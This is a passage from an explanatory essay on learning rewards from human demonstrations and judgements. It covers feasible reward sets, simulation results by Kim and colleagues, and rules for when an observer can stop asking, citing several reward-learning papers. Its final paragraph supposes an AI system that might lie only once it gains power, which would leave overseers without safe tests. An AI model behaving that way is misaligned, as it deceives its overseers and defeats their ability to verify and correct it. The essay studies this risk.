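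The two editors contradict each other, yet both choices narrow the range of s. The narrower range still doesn't settle which reply to send, because the false one is better for any s above 0.5. The result depends heavily on the declared limits. If the observer treats the first editor as perfect, s can be at most 0.5 and the accurate reply is never worse. If the observer treats both editors as perfect, only s = 0.5 remains, and the observer would read their disagreement as exact indifference.

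Adding people can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and the right reward stays in it if the declared limits are true. Kim and colleagues also prove that a new person will certainly shrink the set if they spend enough time in situations nobody has covered. In their units, the person's declared limit has to be smaller than the share of time they spend in those new situations divided by the number of situation-and-action pairs already in the record. With ten such pairs and half the time spent in new situations, the limit would have to be below 0.05.

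Kim and colleagues simulated people on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts, where each person knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best routes fell short under the reward they recovered. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with all 20. With a standard method, which assigns high reward to whatever people do often, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools.

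These results describe single rewards that Kim and colleagues picked from the feasible set. They had to pick one because the set always contains a reward that values everything equally, which is useless for training. Their rule picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators' behaviour from some behaviour known to be poor. The method's performance therefore also depends on this rule, and on limits that they acknowledge an observer may not know.

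### When to stop asking

An observer rarely needs to find the one right reward function. The observer can stop observing once every case that will arise has an action that is best under all the remaining candidates, because the differences between them no longer affect which action to take.

With Boolean rewards, this can happen almost immediately. Suppose there are ten features, the assistant can always write a reply that has all of them, and raters have approved one such reply. That single judgement leaves 2^1023 candidates, or about 9 × 10^307. All of them rate this kind of reply good, and with only two values nothing can be better than good. The assistant needs no more answers to decide what to send. (With graded rewards, another reply might be better still, so the observer can stop only if an approved reply is good enough.)

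If only "good if accurate" and "good if it cites a source" remain, and the assistant often has to choose between replies like the Canberra and Sydney ones, the observer should ask for a judgement of one of those replies. Asking can be worthwhile even if one of the rules is improbable. For example, if the source rule has a probability of 5% and the choice will come up 1,000 times, always sending the accurate reply means a 5% chance of 1,000 bad replies, or 50 on average. One reliable judgement of either reply would remove that risk. Asking has no benefit if the choice never comes up.

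Some common stopping rules don't account for this. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares its own rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the robot's best plan hasn't changed for a set number of demonstrations, and the second when the plan correctly predicts held-back demonstrations. Both would stop too early if accuracy and sources always coincided in the demonstrations, because the source rule would predict every held-back example and the robot would have no reason to change its plan. The paper's own rule stops when *regret*, the value lost by following the robot's plan instead of the best one, falls below a chosen threshold. Regret stays high, and the robot keeps asking for demonstrations, as long as the accuracy rule still has enough weight and the calculation includes cases where one feature appears without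 the other.

Another approach is to stop when the next question would yield too little information to justify the effort of asking it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses this rule, which came close to the best possible stopping point with simulated users in four tasks. But a question can yield information about the reward without helping with the decision at hand. For example, the earlier record of four judgements leaves 16 candidates. Asking about a blunt, accurate reply without a source (100) would then yield one bit, but wouldn't help at all in choosing between the Canberra reply (110) and the Sydney reply (011). Asking about the Canberra reply would also yield one bit, and would help with that choice.

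*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) presents a method that chooses questions to learn only the differences between reward functions that affect behaviour. It beat earlier methods by up to 85% at learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

How much the observer can leave open depends on the range of cases the reward has to cover. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also counts only differences in behaviour, but it requires the behaviour to match in every possible task. It proves that two rewards which depend only on the situation can then differ only by a constant added everywhere. An observer who wants a reward for unlimited use has to learn nearly all of it. One with a short list of cases can stop much sooner, but has to start asking again if a new kind of case turns up, like the moved coin in CoinRun.

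Sometimes the observer knows which case would distinguish the candidate reward functions but can't safely set it up, as with a system that might lie only once it had power. The observer may then run out of safe tests while the remaining candidates still imply opposite decisions about whether to trust the system.
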